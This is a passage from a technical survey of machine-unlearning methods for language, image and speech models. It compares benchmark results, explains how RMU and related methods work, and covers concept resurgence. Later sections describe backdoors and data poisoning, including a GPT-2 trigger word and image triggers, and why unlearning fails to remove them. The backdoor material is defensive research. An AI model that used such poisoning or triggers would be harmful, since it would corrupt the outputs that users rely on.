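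### Comparisons on the same model and data

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.2-1B, using 10% of TOFU as the forget set. The last two columns measure the probability the model assigns to the answers it was meant to forget and how much its own replies overlap with them. The table includes RMU, which works on internal activations, for comparison.

| | Usefulness | Probability of forgotten answers | Overlap with forgotten answers |
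|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Gradient difference | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.339 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| SimNPO | 0.597 | 0.842 | 0.734 |
| RMU | 0.572 | 0.106 | 0.322 |
| PDU | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 |

BLADE has the best combined score, 0.80, but retraining without the data scores only 0.68, because the score rewards a model for forgetting more than retraining would achieve. RMU comes closest to the retrained model of these methods. BLADE is the better choice only if the company wants the answers hidden.

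SimNPO appears to have forgotten almost nothing. Yet *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which provides a shared collection of methods and tests, ranked it first in an earlier comparison. Its TOFU scores include privacy, which is high when the unlearned model tells an attacker no more than a retrained model would about whether the forgotten text was in the training data.

| | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
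|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials, while Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran SimNPO and most of the other rivals at default settings. Tuning can't fully explain the difference in results, because Li and colleagues tuned SimNPO too and still found that it forgot far too little. The ranking also depends on the scoring. SimNPO ranks first here because it forgets about as much as retraining does, whereas AltPO, NPO and gradient difference forget more and lose nearly all their privacy score. Dorna and colleagues warn that combining the same measurements differently gives a very different ranking.

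No single method is best across these results, though gradient ascent is mainly useful as an example of what to avoid. NPO with a retention loss is a reasonable baseline when the company has the resources to tune it. SimNPO suits a request to remove data, provided somebody checks that the data are gone. With AltPO, the model forgot a lot and stayed useful, which may be enough when the target is a fictional character but is awkward when it is a real person.

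All of these methods take little compute compared with retraining. On the 1-billion-weight model, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues needed about one minute for gradient ascent, two for gradient difference, four for SimNPO, six for NPO and thirteen for BLADE. BLADE used 12 gigabytes of GPU memory, and NPO used 29. With a larger model and the Harry Potter books, NPO took 94 minutes and BLADE took 112. Tuning requires repeated runs, so 27 trials of NPO on the books would take around 42 hours.

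### How a bad run shows

The clearest sign is repetition. After gradient ascent, one of Li and colleagues' models answered question after question with "always always always", including one about which city the Acropolis is in. All three of its scores on the forget set were 0.00, which on their own would suggest perfect forgetting.

Damage often appears first in questions about topics close to the forgotten material. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues took models that had unlearned other books and asked them about Marmeladov, a character in *Crime and Punishment*, which the models were supposed to remember. The model treated with gradient difference produced a jumble of Cyrillic, and the one treated with RMU called him "Ruslan Meinardov". If a method trains the model to say "I don't know", the damage appears as refusals to answer questions about other authors or everyday facts.

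A model can also lose fluency only on the forget set. When asked what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, a model treated with the sequence version of the belief method produced the phrase "agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language". Toufikuzzaman and colleagues defend BLADE's meaningless strings because a plausible falsehood could mislead users, and they suggest replacing the strings with "I don't know". Their concern about users is fair, but BLADE also forgets too much by the standard of MUSE. It scored between 50 and 88 on a test for traces of the forgotten text, where a retrained model would score about zero. BLADE's creators interpret these high scores as clean forgetting because the model does well on retained data.

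A fluent wrong answer is harder to notice because it looks like normal output and lowers the forgetting scores just as a good answer would. The company can catch many of these problems by running its whole list of questions through the model every few training steps and having someone read the replies.

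## Changing internal representations, concepts or outputs

A model trained not to produce one sentence about Orlovec's birthplace may still state the same fact in other words. Some methods therefore change the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, before the model has chosen any words. Others subtract a set of weight changes, edit a few chosen neurons, or leave the weights unchanged and control the model's inputs or outputs.

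### RMU: misdirecting the activations

Li and colleagues introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) along with the WMDP benchmark. It works as follows.

1. Choose a layer ℓ fairly early in the network. For models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this is often layer 7 of 32.
2. Draw a random vector u, with every entry between 0 and 1, and scale it to length 1. This vector stays fixed throughout training. Multiplying it by a number c gives the target.
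3. Run the forget set through the model and measure the squared distance between each token's activation at layer ℓ and the target.
4. Run the retain set through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and measure the squared distance between their activations at layer ℓ.
5. Adjust the weights in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ to reduce a weighted sum of the two distances.

If h(t) is the current activation for token t and h₀(t) is the original one, the loss is

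(average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set) + α × (average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set)

For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set. They got worse results when the retain text was closely related to the forget set, because it tended to teach the model the forgotten material again. With only general text in the retain set, the loss doesn't directly protect the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

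On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Guessing would score 25% on either. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would justify the damage to the model.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains how RMU affects answers about the forgotten subject. If RMU has worked, every token in a question about that subject has nearly the same activation at layer ℓ, c·u plus a small error. The later layers therefore receive little information about what was asked, and the model becomes less confident in each token it generates and gives wrong or nonsensical answers. A retain-only model would instead make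 a sensible guess from the remaining data, so RMU suits hazardous knowledge better than requests to remove data.

RMU is less effective in the middle and later layers because activations there can be longer than the target length c, which prevents the forgetting loss from converging. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU makes most layers usable by setting each target's length in proportion to that of the original activation. A variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) adds random noise to the original activation instead of replacing it with a fixed target.

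The right value of c also varies widely. When *REVS* (2024) adapted RMU to remove single pieces of private data from Llama-3-8B, tuning gave c = 1 for social security numbers and c = 1,000 for email addresses.

### KUDA: choosing the layers and protecting other knowledge

RMU's creators found suitable layers by trial and error. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose them with causal tracing in *KUDA*. They run the model on a factual prompt and save its activations, then add noise to the prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong. Next, they restore one saved activation at a time and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. They look for layers where restoring the feed-forward part recovers the most probability, because earlier research suggests that this part works like a lookup table for facts.

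KUDA has no random target. Its forgetting loss only pushes an activation away from its original direction:

ℓ_f = −(2/β) log σ(β(1 − cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the current and original activations, and σ is the same function as in SimNPO. A smaller β means stronger forgetting. A second term penalises changes to activations on the retain set.

Before each update, KUDA also removes the part of it that would affect retained knowledge. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. After a change ΔW, the output is

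x(W + ΔW) = xW + xΔW

If xΔW = 0 for every input x in the retain set, the layer's output on that set does not change. For example, if the third number in every retained input is zero, training can change the third row of W freely. Real inputs rarely have a component that is always zero, and requiring xΔW to be exactly zero would also prevent much of the forgetting. KUDA therefore allows changes along directions in which the retained inputs have only small components.

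The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP and on MMLU.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B: original | 63.8 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B: RMU | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Zephyr-7B: KUDA | 29.9 | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-8B: original | 74.2 | 45.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B: RMU | 36.5 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B: KUDA | 28.4 | 26.2 | 68.9 |

On the older Zephyr, the two methods perform about the same. On Qwen3, KUDA causes more forgetting and much less damage than RMU. Fang and colleagues attribute RMU's poor result to the newer model's different design, but c varies so much between settings that less suitable tuning could explain part of it.

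KUDA can also make a model forget too much. On the BBC articles in MUSE, it reduced the score on questions about forgotten articles to 0.3, while a model never trained on them scored 33.3. The score on retained articles fell only slightly, from 55.0 to 53.1. Causal tracing takes two to three hours but is done only once per model, and each training pass takes 6 to 12 minutes.

### Subtracting a task vector

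Another approach is to teach a copy of the model more of the unwanted material and then move the original in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues call the difference between the two sets of weights a task vector. If θ is the original model and θ_f is the copy after fine-tuning on the forget set, the unlearned model is

θ′ = θ − λ(θ_f − θ)

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting the vector with λ = 1 lowers the original weight to 0.47. The company trains in the ordinary direction, so it avoids the runaway loss of gradient ascent. It can also adjust λ afterwards without retraining.

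The vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so subtracting it can also remove abilities the model should keep. If the forget set consists of short biographies of novelists, the copy also gets better at writing such biographies in general, and subtraction makes the original model worse at it. The method also relies on the assumption that moving the weights in the opposite direction undoes what fine-tuning would teach, which may not be true in a large network.

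### Editing the neurons that seem to hold a fact

A more targeted approach finds the few neurons responsible for a fact and changes only those. *SIMU* (2025) describes a common way to find them, which adds up gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's memory of the forget set. An engineer can then switch off the highest-scoring neurons or limit further training to them. Most experiments with this approach used models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, so they provide little evidence about models that write whole answers.

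Switching neurons off can do as much harm to retained facts as to forgotten ones. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the pruning method MANU on a model that had memorised profiles of invented people. The model's score for facts linked to pictures of the people it was supposed to forget fell from 7.48 to 3.95 out of 10, and its score for the people it was supposed to remember fell from 7.69 to 3.80.

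The places where a fact matters in a model may not be the best places to edit. Causal tracing finds places where restoring an activation brings the answer back. But a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, so a high score may mark a place that only carries it. In KUDA, Fang and colleagues found that some high-scoring layers were poor choices, and they added a rule that favours a block of neighbouring layers near the middle of the high-scoring group.

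*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes between the layers that look up a fact and the later layers that extract it for an answer. Blocking only the extraction leaves the fact in the activations, and an attacker may find another way to get it out. The paper therefore argues for editing the lookup layers. To find these layers for facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations at each layer.

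Methods for locating a fact in a model's weights are hard to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores it. Comparing two methods shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location before training. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group, while ordinary text could change all of them. They then drew the people to forget from three groups and the people to keep from the other three.

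Current unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks recovered the details. When Boglioni and colleagues limited a simple gradient-based method to the right weights, it erased the details thoroughly, and the erasure withstood those attacks. So locating the right weights would help a great deal if anyone could do it. But an ordinary model may have no such set of weights, since nothing in its training confines a person's details to 5% of the network.

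### Leaving the weights alone

A company that cannot or does not want to retrain its model can change the prompt instead. In-context unlearning (ICUL), a method from Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, was designed for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. To unlearn a positive review, the operator starts the prompt with that review labelled "negative", then adds several other reviews with correct labels, and then the user's question. Models are often unusually confident about examples from their training data, and the false label is meant to lower that confidence to the level expected for an unfamiliar review. The operator needs no access to the weights, but has to keep the forgotten review and send it with every query. *ICCU* (2026), designed for successive unlearning requests, uses rules for refusing to answer.

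*Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) presents SPUL, which learns a soft prompt. This is a short series of vectors, not necessarily corresponding to any words, that the system places before the user's text. Training adjusts only these vectors, so that the model loses the link between forgotten texts and their labels but still labels other texts correctly. In a plot of the model's internal representations, the soft prompt clearly separated the forget set from the retain set. SPUL seems to have learned to recognise the texts it is supposed to make the model forget, since there is no particular reason for a model trained only on the retain set to separate the two. The paper nevertheless presents the separation as a success.

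An output filter uses a word list or a classifier to check the finished answer, and blocks or replaces anything forbidden. It is simple to update, but a word list misses indirect answers.

Some methods, including EASE, intervene while the model is producing its answer. *Just Forget About It* (Suriyakumar, 2025) describes another, contrastive decoding, which uses two small models as proxies for a large one. Only one of the small models is trained on the material to be forgotten. For each possible next token, the system adds the difference between the small models' scores to the large model's score. Llama-2-7B models were enough to steer Llama-2-70B, so the larger model didn't need to be trained.

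*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) changes activations temporarily, without training. It cut Zephyr-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly below the 28.2% that Li and colleagues achieved with RMU, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Because the method leaves every weight unchanged, a WMDP score near chance cannot show that knowledge has been removed from the weights.

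Like other forms of suppression, these methods can be enough while the provider keeps the weights private and the complaint is only about the model's answers. Fang and colleagues leave them out of their comparison because an attacker might recover the knowledge from the activations, but this risk matters less if outsiders cannot see the activations. Once the provider releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the prompt, the added vectors or the filter.

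### Erasing a concept from an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. Cross-attention layers use the prompt to guide each step. Unlearning usually targets a concept, which in practice means a piece of text such as "Jennifer Aniston", "Iron Man" or the name of a painter whose style the model can copy.

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) tested seven methods of erasing concepts. ESD fine-tunes the model so that, when a prompt names the concept, the model removes noise as if there were no prompt. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula, so it needs no training run. MACE combines a formula with fine-tuning. SalUn finds the weights that most affect the concept, then fine-tunes those.

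Many methods replace the erased concept with another, for instance by making a celebrity's name produce a different person. As with AltPO, this is a revision rather than a contraction. *Unleashing Uncertainty* (Spartalis, 2025), a MUGen workshop paper, proposes SAFEMax, which instead makes the model more uncertain about what to draw. In early experiments it was much more efficient than existing methods, but they did not establish whether it resists attempts to restore the concept.

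The Genμ challenge, held at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, set out a common test for such methods. Thakral, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Genμ*, combine five measures into one score:

- whether the model stops drawing the target;
- whether it still draws unrelated concepts;
- whether it still draws closely related ones;
- whether the target stays hidden when the prompt is carefully reworded;
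- whether it stays hidden under adversarial prompts.

Entrants have to erase a single concept, several at once, and several in sequence. All five measures test the model with prompts, so a method could score well and still fail when someone trains the model further.

### Erased concepts that come back

Developers often fine-tune an image model to improve it or to add new subjects. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with three kinds of object. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the model still drew what they had tried to erase.

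| | Celebrities: after erasure | Celebrities: after fine-tuning | Objects: after erasure | Objects: after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The researchers call the return of erased concepts after fine-tuning "concept resurgence". The fine-tuning images did not show the erased concepts, and nobody was trying to restore them. EraseDiff had the best result on celebrities before fine-tuning, which is a good reason not to rank methods by that result alone.

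UCE hardly changed in either test, so resurgence on this scale is not inevitable. But UCE is not a general solution, because when it was used to erase violent and other unsafe content, the model still produced such content 65% of the time, even before fine-tuning. In at least one of the object tests, models treated with UCE, ESD, MACE or SDD could also draw an erased object, such as a car, after fine-tuning when the user asked for a permitted one, such as an aeroplane.

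To find out why concepts return, the researchers analysed a much simpler, linear diffusion model. Fine-tuning partly restores an erased concept whenever the fine-tuning updates overlap with the directions in which erasure changed the weights. Even a small overlap can have a large effect if the loss is nearly flat in those directions, because the weights can then move a long way without changing the loss much. The exact percentages may not apply to generators newer than Stable Diffusion v1.4, which dates from 2022, but the argument about overlap does not depend on the model's age.

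### Forgetting a voice

Modern text-to-speech systems can copy a voice from a three-second recording, even if the speaker was never in the training data. Retraining without a person's recordings therefore does not stop the system from imitating her. Unlearning would have to remove the system's ability to copy her voice while preserving its ability to copy others.

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduces Teacher-Guided Unlearning, a method for training a speech system to stop copying particular people's voices. It uses VoiceBox, which can copy the voice in a recording or, if given only text, speak in a random voice. For each recording of a person to be forgotten, the original system reads the text aloud in a random voice, and the new system is trained to produce that voice when given the recording. The new system is still trained to copy everyone else's voice.

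The randomness is important because if the system always disguised her by raising the pitch, a user could lower it and recover her voice. Kim and colleagues therefore measure forgetting with a score called spk-ZRF. They compare the voice the unlearned system produces from her recording with a voice the original system produces from the text alone, and subtract the average difference from 1. A score near 1 means that her recording has little effect on the voice. Their method had the highest score of those tested, but it was only 2.95% above the original system's, so the measure doesn't separate forgetting from copying very sharply.

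*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) presents TruS, a system that works without further training. It steers the activations that carry a speaker's identity and leaves emotion and rhythm largely unchanged. It also works for people who were not in the training data. Like other methods that do not change the weights, it protects a speaker only while the provider controls the system.

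### Forgetting a person but still seeing the picture

A company may want a model that accepts both images and text to forget the name and salary of a woman in a photograph but still be able to describe her hair. Zeng and colleagues, based mainly at Hefei University of Technology in China, built a benchmark for this from 1,000 invented people with computer-generated faces. Their method, SMFA, appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2026.

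SMFA trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set and records the resulting weight changes. It separately fine-tunes the original model on a few examples to keep and records those changes. SMFA cancels a forgetting change when the two changes to that weight have opposite signs and the forgetting change is much larger, after adjusting for the overall size of each set of changes. It then adds the remaining forgetting changes to the original model.

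When 5% of the people were to be forgotten, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score for facts linked to their pictures fell from 7.48 to 4.73 out of 10. A model that had never seen the profiles scored 1.46, so the unlearned model still had much of the information. The score for retained people fell from 7.69 to 6.56, and the score for describing the forgotten people's pictures fell only from 7.56 to 7.02. Plain training on "I don't know" lowered the score for forgotten facts about as much (to 4.77), but did more damage to retained facts (6.03) and picture descriptions (6.31).

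The benchmark also scores whether answers make sense. Zenglin Shi, who leads the team, described one failure to Wang Min in *Delete the Chat History, and Has the Model Really Forgotten?* (2026). A model treated with an older method repeated a single word when the team asked where someone lived, and gave the same word when asked about a person's hair colour. Shi also acknowledged that questioning can still extract some of the data from a model treated with SMFA.

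### Access, cost and what each method removes

| Method | Access the operator needs | Main cost | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU and KUDA | Weights, forget set and some retain text | A short training run; KUDA adds two to three hours of tracing once per model | The model's normal use of the knowledge; traces may remain in the weights |
| Task-vector subtraction | Weights and forget set | One fine-tuning run | Whatever the fine-tuning strengthened, including style and related facts |
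| Editing located neurons | Weights and forget set | Calculating each neuron's contribution | Whatever those neurons support, often including retained facts |
| ICUL | The prompt | A longer prompt for every query | Nothing from the weights |
| SPUL | The model's input vectors, and its gradients during training | Training a few vectors | Nothing from the weights |
| Output filters | The answers | A check on every answer | Nothing from the weights |
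| Activation redirection and contrastive decoding | Activations or token scores while the model runs | Extra computation for every answer, plus two small models for contrastive decoding | Nothing from the weights |
| Concept erasure in image models | Weights and the concept's name | A formula for UCE; fine-tuning for most others | The link between the prompt and the picture; the ability to draw it often survives |
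| Teacher-Guided Unlearning for voices | Weights and recordings of the speaker | Fine-tuning | Much of the ability to copy that voice, but not voices in general |
| SMFA | Weights, forget set and a few examples to keep | Two fine-tuning runs | Some of the answers, which refusals replace |

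## How the data to be forgotten make unlearning fail

An unlearning method that works well on one forget set can fail on another, even with the same model and settings. According to ICML's programme, Eleni Triantafillou's talk at the MUGen workshop looked for "interpretable factors" behind such failures. Her work with colleagues points to four: how strongly the model has memorised the examples, how far their representations overlap with those of the retain set, how many of the bad examples have been found, and how much those examples have in common. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, and only some of it has a counterpart in research on language models.

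### How strongly the model memorised the examples

A classifier can label many of its training pictures correctly without having seen them, because it has seen plenty of similar ones. Others it gets right only because they were in the training data. Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score measures the difference. For a picture x with label y,

mem = Pr(a model trained with the picture answers y) − Pr(a model trained without it answers y)

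where the probabilities are taken over many training runs. An ordinary photograph of a cat might get the label "cat" 99% of the time with the picture in the data and 98% without it, for a score of 0.01. If somebody has mislabelled a cat as a truck, the figures might be 95% and 2%, for a score of 0.93.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, computed this score for every training picture in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. They then built forget sets of 3,000 pictures with low, medium and high scores. To judge each method, they compared the unlearned model with a retrained one:

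ToW = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test)

ToW stands for "tug of war", and each d is the gap between the two models' accuracy on one set of pictures. Gaps of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.03 give a score of about 0.86, and a perfect match gives 1.

With most methods, the score fell as memorisation rose. Even the original model scored well on the least memorised pictures, since retraining without them would hardly change its answers. SalUn and Random-label, which train the model on wrong labels, did best on the most memorised pictures. They did badly on the least memorised because they pushed accuracy on those pictures below what a retrained model would have.

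The trained model gives Orlovec's birthplace as "Trieste" with probability 0.98, and the retain-only model does so with probability 0.4. The difference, 0.58, is a rough equivalent, for this one fact, of the score for her whole forget set. The birthplace of a famous novelist, which hundreds of retained pages also mention, would score close to zero. Forgetting it would be easy if the aim is to remove data but very hard if the aim is to hide the fact. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) also notes that difficulty depends on how people judge forgetting as well as on what they delete.

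### Overlap with the retain set

Zhao and colleagues measured overlap in the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer. Let V_F and V_R be the average squared distance of the forget and retain examples from their own centres, μ_F and μ_R, and let μ be the centre of all the data. The entanglement score is

ES = (V_F + V_R) / (½‖μ_F − μ‖² + ½‖μ_R − μ‖²)

The score is high when both sets are widely scattered and their centres are close together. If V_F and V_R are both 4 and each centre is at a distance of 1 from μ, the score is 8. Moving each centre to a distance of 2 lowers the score to 2.

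The team tested forget sets with low, medium and high entanglement scores on four combinations of dataset and network. Every method did worse when entanglement was high. The two relabelling methods declined most, probably because a picture to be forgotten may have a close neighbour in the retain set, so training the model to mislabel the first makes it mislabel the second too.

The experiment varied the data and kept the model fixed, so the highly entangled forget sets may have been hard to unlearn for other reasons as well. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the language model instead. They also found more damage to subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, which the unlearning methods had neither targeted nor protected.

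Whether well-connected facts are harder to unlearn can depend on the method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) mapped which characters appear together in the Harry Potter books, and which US senators and other entities appear together in Wikipedia articles. They scored questions by how well connected the entities in them were, then tested four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. Before unlearning, higher scores correlated with more correct answers (0.39 to 0.51). The correlation stayed positive (0.16 to 0.33) after WHP, a method that trains the model to give generic continuations instead of the facts. It became negative (−0.14 to −0.25) after gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, meaning that the models tended to retain less of the better-connected facts. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share weights with many others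 in the forget set, so each step of gradient ascent damages those weights again.

These correlations are weak. Even −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. To test for a causal effect, the team reworded questions to name better- or less-connected entities while asking the same thing, and the models' recall moved in the predicted directions. But before the rewording, recall after gradient ascent was 0.37 on the well-connected questions chosen for this test and 0.13 on the poorly connected ones, the reverse of what the negative correlation implies. The practical result is more convincing. A simple statistical model could predict leaks before unlearning, scoring up to 0.834, where guessing scores 0.5. A company could use something similar to decide which questions to test first.

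### Splitting the forget set

A real removal request usually includes both memorised and unmemorised examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed RUM, which sorts the forget set into more uniform parts and unlearns them one after another, possibly with a different method for each. They tested it on 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, a third from each of three levels of memorisation. As a control, they split the same pictures at random. The table gives ToW scores.

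| Method | All at once | Three random parts | Three parts sorted by memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

L1-sparse is fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and NegGrad+ is a form of gradient difference. Random splitting made every method worse, so the benefit comes from sorting the pictures by memorisation. The best result on CIFAR-10, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorised pictures alone, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn on the rest. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ worked best for all three groups, so the CIFAR-10 recipe needs testing before it is used on other data.

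Leaving a third of the forget set alone may be right by the retain-only standard, but it would be hard to explain to someone who had asked for those pictures to be removed. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) criticises RUM because the memorisation scores used for sorting take so much computation. Zhao and colleagues largely answer this with a substitute that needs less computation, based on the model's confidence in each example, which gave similar gains. They left language models, where memorisation is defined differently, to future work.

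### When nobody has found all the bad data

In the cases so far, the forget set was complete. To repair a model trained on mislabelled or poisoned data, somebody first has to find the bad examples, and they will probably miss some. The discovery rate is the share of bad examples they find.

Many methods first erase the unwanted material, which damages the model, and then repair it by training on the retain set. *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?* (Triantafillou, 2024) reports that the top entries in a 2023 competition with more than 1,000 teams worked this way. But any bad examples that nobody found are still in the retain set, so repairing the model trains the same fault back in. Full retraining has the same problem, so a model trained only on the retain set is no longer the right target for unlearning.

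How much of the fault returns depends on the data's statistical regularity, a term used in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025). Suppose an attacker has added a yellow square to 1,000 pictures and labelled them all "aeroplane", and the company finds only 800 of them. The model still learns from the other 200 that a yellow square means "aeroplane", and it will apply this rule to the 800 and to any new picture with a square. If the 1,000 pictures instead have random wrong labels, the model learns no general rule from the 200 missed pictures, and the harm is mostly confined to them.

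Schoepf and colleagues tested existing methods at discovery rates from 10% to 100% and at three levels of regularity: random label errors, labels swapped between two classes, and a shared trigger. The methods worked for some combinations and failed badly for others. Potion, designed for triggers, looks for a small group of weights behind the fault and weakens them. Random errors have no such group, so searching for one ruins the model. Example-tied dropout reserves some neurons for the peculiarities of individual examples during training and switches them off afterwards. This removes random errors well but not triggers, because a trigger is a shared pattern and ends up in the neurons that stay on.

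An incomplete text in the forget set is a much smaller problem than a missed example. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that RMU and NPO still worked on language models when the forget-set texts were incomplete, rewritten or watermarked, provided the core meaning survived. Such texts still identify what to remove, whereas a missed poisoned example keeps training the model in the wrong direction.

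### REM: diverting the fault into spare neurons

REM accepts that the repair step will bring some of the fault back, and tries to control where it goes.

1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. Apply NPO to the known bad examples, using only the original neurons, until accuracy on those examples falls below a threshold (20% in the experiments).
3. Repair the model on all the training data, including the known bad examples. Every example passes through the original neurons and through its own random selection of the new ones, except that all the known bad examples share one selection. Meanwhile, keep applying NPO to the original neurons, so that the easiest place to learn the fault is the shared path.
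4. Delete the new neurons.

The undiscovered bad examples have random paths, but these partly overlap with the shared path. In a test that used a trigger, with half the bad examples discovered, the original neurons at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the corrupted pictures. After unlearning, they did so for about 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

The table gives averages over all ten discovery rates and all three kinds of fault, with 1,000 corrupted pictures. "Healed" is the percentage of corrupted pictures that the model now labels correctly, and the combined score multiplies this by accuracy on clean test pictures. The first three columns are for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, and the last is for a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers.

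| | Healed | Clean accuracy | Combined | Combined, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 | 51.0 |
| Retrained without known bad data | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 55.3 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 | ran out of memory |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| NPO | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

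REM clearly performs best here, using the same settings throughout. But these networks had half their usual capacity, and smaller networks memorise fewer errors to begin with. On a full-capacity ResNet-9, REM healed only 65% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 55% for NPO.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the diversion. Schoepf and colleagues call it essential, but when they replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set and kept the continued NPO, the combined score fell only from 73.4 to 69.8. That score is an average, so the loss on triggers may be larger. They tested REM only on image classifiers. They expect it to work in larger models and other kinds of transformer, which is plausible but unproven. REM also needs the full training set, which few people working with a downloaded language model will have.

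### Poison that stays even when all of it is known

Finding every bad example doesn't guarantee success either. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight practical methods the complete list of poisoned examples. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation that the original training took, and the team also tried 4, 6 and 8%. They used a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, which they fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The poison made up 1.5 to 2.5% of the training data and came in several kinds:

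- indiscriminate poison, which lowers the image classifier's accuracy in general;
- targeted poison, which makes it mislabel particular pictures;
- a backdoor in GPT-2, which lets a trigger word such as "Disney" determine the verdict on a review;
- Gaussian poison, which is random noise that does little harm but leaves a measurable trace.

The Gaussian poison works as a tracer because the researchers know exactly what noise they added. For each poisoned example, they calculate

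I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where ξ is the noise, ε its standard deviation, and g the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean input. If the model has no trace of the noise, I averages zero. Most of the methods looked successful on a standard test that uses the model's loss to guess whether an example was in the training data. The tracer showed that none of them had fully removed the poison from the image classifier.

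No method worked against every kind of poison. Further training on clean data worked fairly well against indiscriminate poison, raising accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7% in the worst case, compared with 89.2% for retraining, but it typically failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of both in the image classifier but not in GPT-2, and against indiscriminate poison it reduced the image classifier's accuracy to chance. *MUBox* (2025), a separate evaluation using ResNet-18, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack.

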